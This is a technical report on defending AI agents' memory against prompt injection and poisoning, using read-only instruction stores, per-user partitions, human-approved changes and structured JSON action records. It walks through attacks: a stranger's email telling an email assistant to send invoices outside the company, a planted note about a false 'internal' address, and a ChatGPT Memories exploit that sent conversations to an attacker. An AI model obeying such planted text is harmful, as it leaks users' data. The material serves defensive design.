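# Storing an AI agent's memory as data: structured action records and read-only instructions

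## How an agent's memory works and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or an email client. The model retains nothing between steps, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, stores what has happened so far and includes it in the model's input at every step, along with the developer's instructions and the user's request. If hostile text gets into that stored material, it can steer the agent's actions, sometimes weeks later.

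Developers defend against this in two ways. They write every past action as a structured record, in JSON (a plain-text format of named fields and values) or tagged markup, so that the model treats it as data about what happened rather than as an instruction to follow. They also divide memory so that the agent can read its governing instructions but cannot change them.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) sets out the loop as an algorithm. It covers agents like the open-source OpenClaw, which run on a user's own machine with access to files, mail and a command line. The harness waits for an event, such as an incoming message or a timer. It then fetches the session state and any stored memory that looks relevant, and combines them with descriptions of the available tools to build a system prompt, the block of instructions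 and background that begins every call to the model. The harness sends the model a list consisting of the system prompt and the user's message, then appends the model's reply to the list. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the list again. It repeats this until the model signals that it is done or the loop reaches a step limit.

The model works only from its context, which is all the text it receives for one step. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless by default, meaning that the calling program sends the full conversation with each request. The caller can include synthetic earlier replies that Claude never wrote. So when an agent "remembers" sending an email, it is reading a line of text in the request, and if someone has edited that line, the model has no second copy to compare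 it with. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but the model still depends on text that another program kept for it.

Before the model processes a context, software splits it into tokens, short pieces of text encoded as numbers, and arranges them in one sequence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists this flattening among the weaknesses that attackers exploit, because the sequence has no structural division between instructions and data. A related weakness on its list is that the model cannot reliably tell where each passage came from once text from several sources shares a context. A harness can add labels, but they become more tokens in the same sequence.

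### Working memory and long-term memory

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) defines an agent's working memory as whatever fits in the context at a given step. Long-term memory is stored outside the context, in files or a database, and remains after a session ends. The harness copies pieces of it back into the context when they seem useful.

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a client's billing address. Experience memory holds past actions and their results. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps, such as how to file an invoice, that the agent loads and follows when it gets a matching task. An action record, which stores the tool the agent called, the arguments and the result, is experience memory. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target because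 its contents directly govern what the agent does.

Researchers use different names for these kinds of memory. Du uses the psychological terms "episodic" and "semantic" for roughly the experience and factual kinds, while Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, count stored procedures as a form of experience. Their survey also notes that short-term and long-term memory need not be separate components. They differ in when the system performs three operations. Formation selects what to keep from the latest step; evolution merges, corrects or discards entries; and retrieval brings some of them back. Hostile text must get through formation and survive evolution before an attacker can benefit from its retrieval.

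An agent can lose a rule from its memory without being attacked. When the context fills up, many harnesses have the model summarise the older part and drop the original, which is called compaction. Du gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have been through at least three rounds of summary, and a rare detail from the first day, such as an instruction never to call the production database directly, tends to be lost by the third. Du says the example mirrors problems reported in deployed chatbots and coding assistants. This is a good reason to keep governing rules out of the history.

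### The parts of a context

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the context at step t as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

where p is the user's prompt, d is external data such as a web page or a database reply, k is static knowledge, and h is the interaction history. In a follow-up on web-browsing agents, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, count the system prompt and the agent's code as part of k. The model is then a function M that takes the whole context and assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions. The agent carries out the likeliest one, and the new exchange goes into h for the next step.

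Suppose an email assistant has one rule from its developer: never send invoices outside the company. The user, an employee, has asked it to deal with the unread mail. So far it has searched the inbox for unread messages, opened one from a colleague in accounts who wanted a copy of the March invoice, and sent her the invoice. Now it opens the next message, in which a stranger makes an ordinary enquiry but also tells the assistant to send the company's invoices to an outside address.

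| Part of the context | In the email assistant | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| p, user prompt | The request to deal with the unread mail | The user |
| d, external data | The body of the message it has just opened | Anyone who can send mail to that inbox |
| k, static knowledge | The invoice rule and the tool descriptions | The developer, and also the agent if the harness lets it edit the file |
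| h, interaction history | Records of the three past actions, plus any saved notes | The harness, which copies in the model's output and the tools' results |

The stranger has no access to h. But opening the message was an action, so at the next step the history contains a fourth record, with the stranger's text as its result. Text that came in as d has become part of h without a break-in.

In the formula, k has no subscript t because static knowledge should stay the same from step to step, but whether it does depends on the harness. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that can modify their own code, and for those agents k may not stay the same. The harness can make k static by keeping it in a read-only part of memory, which the agent can read but not change. The writable part is everything that the agent, or a process acting for it, may add to or edit.

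Structured action records instead change how h is laid out, while the same people still contribute to it. The stranger's message appears as the value of a "result" field inside the fourth record, not as loose prose after the third. The harness tracks which of the four parts each passage belongs to, but the model receives only the sequence. Structured records are an attempt to give the model some of that information.

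### Injection and poisoning

Untrusted text is text that someone other than the user or developer could have written. In an instruction injection the model obeys untrusted text as if it were an instruction; much of the literature calls this prompt injection. If the assistant sends the invoices to the stranger, that is an instruction injection through d. (Two relatives work differently. In agent data injection the model mistakes untrusted text for trusted data, such as a sender's name, and in plan injection the attacker tampers with the agent's stored list of steps.)

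Memory poisoning means getting hostile content into stored memory so that it affects later steps or sessions. Patlan and colleagues distinguish two routes. An attacker can change the storage directly, through misconfigured permissions, a compromised system or an insider. An earlier injection can also lead the agent to save the hostile content, so the attacker doesn't need access to the database. In the email assistant example, the second route would have to start with the stranger's message making the assistant save a note, perhaps that a certain outside address belongs to the accounts department.

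Dash and colleagues observe that an ordinary injection needs the hostile text in the context every time, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. But they also say the attacker must trigger that write, control what the agent writes, and depend on a later session to retrieve it. An early flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS allowed all three steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recounts how an injection in an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the web address of an invisible image.

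Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends on what counts as a success. Dash and colleagues report an average of 50.46% across two agents, but they count an attack as successful when the hostile instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in the memory store, whether or not the agent later acts on it. Pirch and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reaches its goal within three trials. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it produces a higher success rate than counting each try separately. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 49% chance of working at least once in three independent tries.

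The other measure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes correctly. It is needed because an agent that did nothing would be the safest. Patlan and colleagues discuss this tradeoff for ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose agents can trade cryptocurrency. Removing the ability to send funds would lower the risk from injected requests, but it would also make the agent impractical for people who want automated trading. Similarly, an email assistant without a send function would never break the invoice rule, but it couldn't answer email.

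### Alteration, obedience and truth

Claims about safe memory tend to run together three questions. Can an attacker alter the text? Will the model obey it? Is it true?

The harness can prevent changes to a rule with an ordinary access check. If the agent has no means of writing to the file that contains the invoice rule, no email can change the rule. But the harness's check doesn't ensure that the model will follow the rule rather than the stranger. Even if the rule remains unchanged in a read-only file, something later in the context can sway the model into breaking it. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the instruction files in the agents they studied, which guide the model's output but do not enforce anything.

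Neither technique checks whether a memory is true, so this is the question people most easily forget. Suppose the assistant has saved the note about the accounts department's address. The note is valid JSON, nobody has tampered with it since, and the model reads it as data, as intended. When the colleague in accounts asks for another invoice, the assistant sends it to the address in the note. The invoice rule is intact and the model has tried to follow it, but the invoice still leaves the company because the model relied on an outsider's claim about which addresses are inside.

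In *ClawMMU*, Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which an agent summarises a forged invoice into its memory and weeks later pays the attacker's bank account. They propose a harness that labels each piece of memory with its origins and authority, and checks the labels before any tool call. The payment would then fail unless the user approved it, because the account number came from an untrusted source. They claim that untrusted content could neither gain the user's authority nor trigger an external action such as a payment. They expressly do not claim that the model will decide correctly or that what it has derived and stored is correct. They had not yet implemented the design when they described it.

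### Writable or executable, but not both

Processors had a similar problem. A computer keeps programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker who can get bytes into a data area may be able to make the processor run them as code. Operating systems divide memory into fixed-size blocks called pages, and the standard defense is a rule that no page can be both writable and executable. A processor flag called the NX ("no-execute") bit helps enforce this rule. If the flag is set for a page, the processor will not run anything on it.

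The two memory techniques only partly reproduce the rule that memory can be writable or executable, but not both. All writes to memory can go through the harness, which is ordinary code and can refuse the same write every time, so it can keep the developer's instructions read-only. But the harness can't make the action records non-executable, because everything in the context affects the probabilities from which the model's next action comes, and no flag can stop a passage from having an influence.

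Training a model to ignore instructions in data makes a bad outcome less likely but does not prevent it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask readers to imagine building memory safety on a "probabilistic NX bit". A check that correctly refuses 99% of the time would be excellent if its failures were random, but an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails and exploit them repeatedly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. A long run of broken defences supports this conjecture, but it has not been proved.

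*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, is a little more guarded. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile text slips into a database command, and concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. A program can send a database the command and the values separately, but a language model receives instructions and data through a single input.

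Another difficulty, which better models would not remove, is that users often want the agent to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both. Tool documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour to be useful. In the email example, the colleague's request for the March invoice was external data, just as the stranger's was. The assistant was right to act on the colleague's request, but it could not have done so if it treated every email as non-executable.

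Christodorescu and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two requests by where each came from and how far it departs from the user's task. They think the closer parallel in computing is a web browser, which routinely runs code from strangers. It can do so because it can usually identify the address each script came from, and because it confines the script to a sandbox, a closed-off area with few permissions. Current agents mostly lack both protections. The source of an instruction is hard to establish once the text is in the context, and the nearest thing to a sandbox is often the model's training to rank some instructions above others.

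## Dividing memory into read-only and writable parts

The harness can block a given kind of write every time, but developers first have to decide which writes it should block. They can list every item the harness stores, identify who must be able to change it, assign it to the read-only or the writable part, and then make the harness enforce the assignment.

### The allocation procedure

The list should cover everything that could reach the model's context at a later step, including material that developers don't usually think of as memory. For the email assistant, this includes the invoice rule and the saved notes, but also the tool descriptions, the current plan and any summary of older steps. The list should also include the permissions table, because an agent that could edit that table could give itself access to everything else.

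Instruction files are easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. This file can import other files, which can import more in turn, up to four levels deep. If the agent can edit an imported file, it can edit part of its own instructions. Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subdirectories when the model opens another file there, so an agent that can't edit the main file may still be able to create a new one that the harness will load. The list therefore has to include places where instruction files could be created, as well as the files that already exist.

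For each item, the developer then asks who must be able to change it for the agent to do its job. The email assistant might improve its tool descriptions, but it can send mail without doing so. When two parties need to change the same item, splitting it usually helps. Suppose one settings file contains the employee's preferred sign-off and the list of company addresses. The agent needs write access to update the sign-off, so a stranger's email could lead it to alter the addresses.

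If neither the agent nor any process acting for it needs to change an item, the item goes in the read-only part. Everything else goes in the writable part, where the agent and those processes have permission for only the operations they need. For example, an agent that has to add notes may not need to delete them.

Enforcement has to cover every route to the storage. A memory tool that blocks changes to the invoice rule doesn't protect it if the assistant can overwrite the file with a shell command. Pirch and colleagues suggest treating the harness like an operating system's kernel and the model like an untrusted user, so that the policy holds even when an attacker controls the model's requests. None of the four agents they studied fully met this standard. The code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. One of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw,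 made some file paths read-only but still allowed arbitrary tools to be registered or a trusted tool to be redirected to an untrusted program.

Telling the model in a prompt not to edit a file doesn't block any of these routes, so if the model makes the call anyway, the write goes through. Anthropic describes even CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". It tells developers to use a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call.

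### The email assistant, item by item

Here is one reasonable allocation for the email assistant, assuming the company has an administrator who maintains the address list and approves new procedures.

| Item | Who can write it | Who reads it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice rule | Developer | Agent, at every step | Developer releases a new version |
| Tool descriptions | Developer | Agent, at every step | Developer releases a new version |
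| Permission table | Developer | Harness | Developer releases a new version |
| Company address list | Administrator | Agent, and the harness before each send | Administrator edits it or approves a proposal |
| Approved procedures | Administrator | Agent, when a task matches | Administrator approves a draft |
| Draft procedures | Agent | Administrator | Agent edits them freely |
| Style preferences | Employee and agent | Agent, in this employee's sessions | Either edits them; the employee can undo a change |
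| Saved notes | Agent | Agent, in this employee's sessions | Agent edits them; the harness keeps old versions |
| Current plan | Agent | Agent, during this task | Agent rewrites it; the harness deletes it afterwards |
| Summary of older steps | Harness, using the model | Agent, in this session | Harness replaces it or rebuilds it from the records |
| Action records | Harness | Agent and auditors | Harness adds records; nobody edits them |

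The first five items form the read-only part. A single function can enforce the whole table, provided that every write goes through it:

```
def write(session, path, operation, value):
    path = real_path(path)               # resolve links and ".." first
    rule = find_rule(path)               # from the permission table
    if rule is None:
        return refuse("unlisted item")
    if session.writer not in rule.writers:
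        return refuse("this writer may not change this item")
    if operation not in rule.operations: # e.g. append but not replace
        return refuse("operation not allowed")
    if rule.owner and rule.owner != session.user:
        return refuse("item belongs to another user")
    keep_old_version(path)
    storage.apply(path, operation, value)
```

The function refuses any path that the table doesn't list, so the agent can't create new instruction files through it. The harness sets `session.writer` to "agent" for every tool call the model makes, even if the model's output includes a claim that the employee approved the change.

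Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, state the requirement formally. For the memory $M_t$ at time t, write authorisation holds if

$$\forall m \in M_t:\; \mathrm{src}(m) \neq \bot \;\wedge\; \mathrm{auth}_W(\mathrm{src}(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1$$

Here src(m) is the source of entry m, ⊥ stands for a missing source, and auth_W is the policy's verdict on whether that source was allowed to write that entry at the time of writing, $t_w(m)$. Lin and colleagues require the verdict to come from evaluating the policy, not from an approval flag set by the writer. If the write tool had an argument called "approved", a prompt-injected model could fill it in.

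The function does not check `value`, so checking the content of a write has to be done separately. Because the agent has permission to save notes, the function would allow a false note about the accounts department's address.

### MemGPT and the products that followed

The layout goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), a system for models with very small contexts (the first GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens). *MemGPT* divided the model's input into three adjoining sections. The system instructions were read-only and explained how to use the memory and its functions. The working context was a fixed-size block of free text that held key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The model could change it only by calling a function. The last section was a first-in, first-out queue of messages, function calls and their results.

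When the input reached a warning level, such as 70% of the context window, the harness prompted the model to save anything important. When the window was full, the harness removed a batch of messages from the queue, combined them with the previous summary to make a new one, and put the new summary at the head of the queue. The original messages remained in a database that the model could search.

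Packer and colleagues were trying to get around the size limit, not to stop attackers. The harness validated the arguments of each function call, but it would have accepted a valid call that saved a stranger's lie. The model could also rewrite the block that held its persona. Packer and colleagues considered this an advantage because the agent could update its memory as its understanding of its objectives and responsibilities changed.

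MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes named sections of text that the harness places at the start of the agent's prompt. Agents can edit these blocks by default, but a developer can set a block's `read_only` field to true so that only the developer can update it. Letta gives a block of company policies as an example. Several agents can share a block, and an update through the API replaces its entire text. If two programs update a block at the same time, the later update overwrites the earlier one, so a badly written script could erase a policy even though agents can't edit it.

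Letta now keeps agent memory as files under git, a version-control system that records every committed change. Letta's *MemFS* recommends using the top level of the memory directory for the agent's identity and "critical workflow rules". The harness loads these files into the system prompt on every turn, but the agent can still edit them with ordinary file tools. Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, an instruction file for agents that use the older directory layout, describes a `read_only` mark that only the server or the user can set on a file. A script on the agent's machine rejects any commit that changes a marked file, and the server checks again when the agent uploads its commits. The server's check matters more because an agent with a shell may be able to bypass the local script.

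Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text documents that appear as directories in the agent's sandbox. The developer can attach up to eight stores when a session starts, each with read-write or read-only access, but can't add or remove any while the session is running. The file system enforces this access, so a read-only store rejects writes from any of the agent's file tools. Read-write is the default, and the document warns that a successful prompt injection could then write malicious content that later sessions would read. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and a read-write store for each user.

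The boundary is looser in coding agents. Claude Code separates CLAUDE.md, which people write, from "auto memory", the notes Claude writes for itself. But users can also ask Claude to add something to CLAUDE.md, so the file isn't read-only for the agent by default. Both kinds of memory load at the start of every session. Organisations can install their own CLAUDE.md in a system directory, and developers can't exclude it with the setting that excludes other instruction files. However, developers can still start a session with all CLAUDE.md loading turned off, including the organisation's file.

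OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a standard profile in which its coding agent, Codex, can write to the project directory but not to the `.codex` directory inside it, unless the user explicitly overrides this. A sample profile makes the project writable and marks one settings directory as "read", and the same setting would protect an instruction file. None of this documentation reports how well these permissions withstand attacks. This report covers tests of protected instruction files later, with the attacks on writable memory.

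### Items that are hard to place

The agent usually has to record user preferences because people state them in conversation, but it makes sense to divide them by what they can affect. An attacker who changes the employee's sign-off causes only embarrassment. If "always treat this address as internal" counts as a preference, the attacker can get the invoices. Preferences that widen what the agent may do therefore belong in the read-only part, where the user changes them on a settings page. The agent can also distort the preferences and claims it does record. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which the agent's stored note sometimes expressed a user's claim with more confidence than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less in a new session.

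Learned procedures are harder to classify, because an agent that can't save them can't learn from experience, but they directly govern its later actions. Agents can also derive new procedures from them. Lin and colleagues report an experiment in which agents derived new skills from earlier ones over several rounds, and some of the early skills were harmful. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. This is a reason to keep a new procedure as a draft until somebody has reviewed it, and to record which earlier items it came from.

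The current plan has to be writable so the agent can adapt to what it finds. If the harness froze the plan before the agent read any untrusted text, the email assistant couldn't add "send the March invoice" after reading the colleague's message. For this assistant, it's better to let the agent rewrite the plan while the harness keeps a separate, unedited copy of the user's original request and gives the agent both at every step. Deleting the plan at the end of each task also limits how long a planted step can last.

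Summaries have no clear author because the model writes them from text that anyone may have supplied. Pirch and colleagues also warn that compaction can make injected material persist. A summary should therefore never replace anything in the read-only part. Claude Code follows this principle for the main project instructions. After compaction, the harness rereads the project's top-level CLAUDE.md from disk and reinserts it, but instructions that a user gave only in conversation can disappear.

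The harness should also keep the originals, since it can't rebuild a bad summary without them. A poisoned message is much easier to remove from memory if few summaries depend on it and each of them covers little else. Lin and colleagues report results from LinEra, a system in which deleting a source also makes everything derived from it unreadable. When the model summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, it erased 3.8%. The score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. The experiment used ten conversations and one small model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

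Action records should be append-only, a permission between read-only and writable. The harness can add a record at every step, but nobody can edit or remove one. Corrections go in as new records. For example, when Amazon's memory service for agents merges memories, it marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*.

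An append-only rule binds only those who go through the harness. To detect changes made directly in the database, AWS recommends storing an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key, with each sensitive record:

$$\text{tag} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{record})$$

The harness computes the tag when it writes the record and again when it reads the record. If the two tags differ, someone has altered the record without knowing the key K. The agent must not have access to the key. Separate tags won't reveal that someone has deleted a record along with its tag, unless the records also carry sequence numbers or each tag covers the previous one. A valid tag also doesn't show that the content is safe, because the harness records and tags the text of the stranger's email when the assistant opens it.

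The log may also contain personal data that the company has to erase. Anthropic lets developers remove the content of an old version while keeping the entry that shows who changed what and when. When an operator restores an earlier state of memory after an attack, the log shouldn't be rolled back too. Lin and colleagues exclude append-only audit history from rollback, which preserves the record of the attack.

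### Promoting a change after human approval

An agent that can't edit its rules can still propose an edit by saving it in the writable part. The harness attaches a provenance label listing the sources the agent had read. A person then compares the old and new text. If they approve the change, the harness copies the new text into the read-only part and keeps the old version.

Suppose the assistant proposes adding an outside address to the company list and explains that the accounts department has a new mailbox. The explanation sounds ordinary, but the provenance label shows that the claim came from a stranger's email, so the administrator rejects the change. If the administrator saw only the explanation, an attacker who had injected instructions into the assistant would in effect write the case for approval. The administrator should also approve changes somewhere the assistant can't act, such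 as a separate settings page. Approving them by email reply would be a poor choice if the assistant can send email.

The harness must install exactly what the administrator read. In Anthropic's memory stores, an update can include a hash, a short fingerprint of the text the editor last saw, and the store rejects the update if the current text no longer matches. Anthropic offers this to stop simultaneous edits from overwriting each other, but a harness could use the same comparison to check that the agent hasn't changed a proposal since the administrator approved it.

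Developers could use Anthropic's "dreaming" sessions to promote many changes together. A session consolidates scattered memories into a new store without changing the original, and the developer then switches later sessions to the new store. A reviewer could inspect the new store before the switch and attach it as read-only. In VerificAgent, a research system described by Lin and colleagues, people similarly audit candidate memories before the system commits them to a frozen set.

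Keeping low-risk preferences writable also helps prevent human review from becoming a formality. Pirch and colleagues note that users get tired of approval requests and tend to grant too much access, which malicious add-ons can exploit. If the assistant asked for approval of every change in tone, the administrator would probably stop reading the requests.

Promotion also slows down agents that are supposed to improve themselves. They can collect experience and draft better procedures, but they can't correct a bad rule, or try out a new one and keep it if it works, so they learn only as fast as somebody reviews their proposals. If the company hires an outside auditor who needs the invoices, the assistant has to keep refusing to send them until the developer changes the rule, even if it understands the situation perfectly. That delay is worth accepting for a rule about sending financial documents,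 but probably not for one about sorting newsletters, which the developer could make writable.

Developers can sometimes avoid the delay by letting the agent tighten its own restrictions without approval. For example, an agent could remove an address from the approved list on its own but need approval to add one. This works for lists and numerical limits, where a program can tell whether a change is stricter, but not for rules in free text. It also lets an attacker disrupt the agent by persuading it to remove every address.

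Lin and colleagues propose a test for whether such restrictions have made memory useless. The evaluator sets a minimum score in advance on tasks that depend on memory. The agent must reach that score with its memory on and fall short of it with its memory off.

### Partitioning by user or session

Partitioning separates memory by whose sessions can read it, whereas the read-only and writable parts differ in who can change them. If every employee's assistant shares one pool of notes, the false address that a stranger plants in one inbox can mislead all of them. If each employee has a separate partition, it can mislead only the assistant that saved it. That assistant will still read the note next week unless the harness also separates memory by session. But the agent would then remember nothing from one session to the next.

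AWS recommends partitioning memory along the boundaries that matter for the workload, such as session, user, customer organisation, agent or group. In its memory service, each memory has a path that includes the user's identifier, which the service fills in from the current session. An access policy outside the agent limits which paths the agent can reach, so if it constructs the wrong path, the request fails. AWS also accepts shared partitions, such as a product knowledge base for all support agents, as long as someone has designed and authorised the sharing.

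Lin and colleagues express the reading rule as

$$R(q, \pi, M_t) \subseteq \{m \in M_t : \pi \in \mathrm{scope}(m)\}$$

where R is the set of entries that the memory returns for query q from user π, and scope(m) is the set of users who may read entry m. They cite experiments with synthetic users in which a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Separate stores prevented this. So did filtering by owner during retrieval, or checking ownership on the results before they reached the model.

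A company will normally need both kinds of division. Only an employee's own assistant should be able to read or write the notes in that employee's partition, while every assistant should be able to read the invoice rule but not change it. Moving an item from a private partition to a shared one requires new approval, even if the item has worked well in the private one. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that the record of past runs explains why an agent learned a skill, but the receiving system still has to decide whether its own users may run it.

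Shared read-only memory also concentrates risk. An assistant compromised by prompt injection cannot alter the company address list, but if the administrator approves a wrong address, or an attacker takes over the administrator's account and adds one, every assistant in the company will use it.

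## Recording past actions as JSON or markup

An append-only log stops anyone from editing an action record afterwards, but the record of opening an email still contains whatever the sender wrote. Once the harness copies that record into the context, the model has to distinguish what the assistant did from what the sender wrote. A structured record should make this easier, because the harness fills in most of the fields and confines outside text to one of them.

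### Defining the fields

The developer starts with a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the values each one may hold. This one would suit the email assistant:

| Field | Allowed values | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `step` | Whole number | The harness's counter |
| `time` | Date and time | The harness's clock |
| `tool` | One of the registered tool names | The function that the harness ran |
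| `args` | Whatever that tool's own schema allows | The model's call, after the harness has checked it |
| `status` | `ok`, `error` or `refused` | The harness |
| `source` | `mail_server`, `internal_email` or `outside_email` | A fixed rule in the harness for each tool |
| `result` | Whatever the tool's output schema allows | The tool, and often an outsider |

The harness runs the tools and already has the details of each call, so it should build the record from those details, not from the model's description. Otherwise a prompt-injected model could log an action that never happened.

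The `source` field is the provenance label. For an opened email, the harness should base this label on the mail server's own check of where the message came from, because senders can forge the "From" line. Zep, a company that sells agent memory, tells developers in its *Memory security best practices* to derive such labels in application code instead of accepting them from the model. Its service also copies the labels from a stored item to any facts and summaries it derives from that item. It doesn't do this for ordinary conversation messages, so a developer who needs labels on facts and summaries derived from them has to store the text another way.

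### Typed fields and free text

The harness can reject any `status` that isn't one of the three in the schema, so nobody can hide a sentence there. A field with n allowed values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 1.6 bits for `status`. Numbers, dates and yes/no fields don't leave room for a sentence either. But the body of an email can be any text, including a sentence addressed to the model.

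Some fields look more restricted than they are. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection* gives the example of web request data. Arcjet sells application security software, and its tools report the paths and headers of incoming requests. An attacker can put any wording in those paths and headers. The company also warns about fields with names like `summary` or `reason`, because a model may use them to decide what to do next. In the email assistant, subject lines, file names and error messages from other servers are free text. Even an email address can have up to 64 characters before the @ sign, which is enough for a short instruction.

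Developers can often replace free text with a narrower value, such as an ID number. When the assistant replies to a message, its call could contain only the message's number, and the harness would look up the address. When it writes to a colleague, the call could contain an entry number from the company address list. Zep similarly advises taking sensitive values from an authenticated system of record, not from memory.

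A typed field can still contain a false value. If a forged invoice gives the total as 9,000 instead of 900, a type check will accept it because 9,000 is also a valid number.

### Serialising and escaping

Serialising means turning the record into text. The harness should leave this to a standard library:

```
def make_record(call, output):
    record = {
        "step": next_step(),
        "time": utc_now(),
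        "tool": call.name,
        "args": call.args,                        # checked before the tool ran
        "status": output.status,
        "source": source_rule[call.name](output), # never set by the model
        "result": output.value,
    }
    check_schema(record)
    return json.dumps(record, ensure_ascii=False)
```

If a tool returns something that the schema doesn't allow, the harness should still log the action with the status `error`, because the action may have had effects.

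Suppose a developer skipped the library and pasted the email's text between two quotation marks. If the email itself contained a quotation mark, a parser would take it for the end of the value and treat what followed as structure. Usually this would just make the record invalid, but a careful attacker could add a new `source` field. Libraries prevent this by escaping the characters that have a special meaning in the format:

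| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | `Profits < 5% & "flat"` |
| JSON string | `"Profits < 5% & \"flat\""` |
| XML element | `Profits &lt; 5% &amp; "flat"` |

The JSON version doesn't escape `<`, which has no special meaning in JSON. A harness that wraps JSON in tags therefore has to replace each `<` with `\u003c`, which a JSON parser turns back into `<`. XML also forbids most control characters, even in escaped form, so the harness has to remove them first. The code sets `ensure_ascii=False` for readability. Without it, Python's JSON library writes every accented or non-Latin letter as a code of at least six characters, which would make a Japanese email several times longer.

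Let $r_x$ be a record with the text x as the email's body. A correct library guarantees that

$$\mathrm{parse}(\mathrm{serialise}(r_x)) = r_x \quad \text{for every text } x$$

as long as JSON can represent all the values. Whatever the stranger writes, a parser recovers the same step number, tool and source, and it finds the stranger's words in the body and nowhere else.

That guarantee doesn't extend to the model, which doesn't parse the record, so the body can influence its next action like any other text in the context. Escaping doesn't prevent this, because it changes only characters that have a special meaning in the format. A sentence asking the assistant to forward the invoices may contain none of these characters, and the serialiser would then leave it unchanged. JSON also can't show which requests the assistant should act on, since the colleague's request and the stranger's both arrive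 in the body field.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends JSON encoding and says that, with an encoded email, it is "unambiguous that this is data, not a directive". That is true for a parser but only a strong hint for the model, and Anthropic also advises developers to screen tool outputs and limit what the agent can do. Zep warns that neither a JSON object nor an XML tag sanitises the content, and that the model can still follow an instruction inside it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that attacks can succeed over 40% of the time against defences that only change the prompt.

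### Storing long results by reference

If the stranger's email is 6,000 characters long and the task takes another 20 steps, the model will receive those 6,000 characters 20 more times. The harness can avoid this by saving the full text separately and recording only a reference to it:

```
{"step":4,"time":"2026-10-05T09:00:14Z","tool":"open_email","args":{"id":42},
 "status":"ok","source":"outside_email","result":{"ref":"r4","chars":6000}}
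```

The harness includes the email's full text in the context once, right after the assistant opens it, and includes only the record at later steps. If the assistant needs the text again, it calls a tool with the reference `r4`, and the harness returns the text with its original label. The harness should generate the reference itself, because a reference based on the subject line would put the sender's words back into the record.

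This saves space and keeps hostile text out of most steps. But the text has its full effect whenever the assistant reads it again, and the first reading may already have changed the plan. With a one-line summary, the assistant would know what `r4` contains, but a model would have to write that summary from the stranger's email, so it would be free text that the stranger could influence. Without a summary, the assistant may fail to reopen something it needs, or guess at its contents.

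### The same three actions in three forms

Suppose the colleague in accounts is called Dana. In prose, the history before the assistant opened the stranger's message might be:

> I searched the inbox for unread messages and found two. I opened the first, in which Dana in accounts asked for the March invoice. I sent it to her.

As JSON records, it would be:

```
{"step":1,"time":"2026-10-05T09:00:02Z","tool":"search_inbox",
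 "args":{"unread":true},"status":"ok","source":"mail_server",
 "result":{"ids":[41,42]}}
{"step":2,"time":"2026-10-05T09:00:05Z","tool":"open_email",
 "args":{"id":41},"status":"ok","source":"internal_email",
 "result":{"from":"dana@firm.example","body":"Could you send me the March invoice?"}}
{"step":3,"time":"2026-10-05T09:00:11Z","tool":"send_email",
 "args":{"to":"dana@firm.example","attach":"march.pdf"},"status":"ok",
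 "source":"mail_server","result":{"sent":true}}
```

Model providers also have their own format for tool calls and results. In Anthropic's version, each action becomes a `tool_use` block, which goes in a message from the model, and a `tool_result` block with a matching identifier, which goes in the message that follows:

```
{"type":"tool_use","id":"c1","name":"search_inbox","input":{"unread":true}}
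{"type":"tool_result","tool_use_id":"c1","content":"{\"ids\":[41,42]}"}

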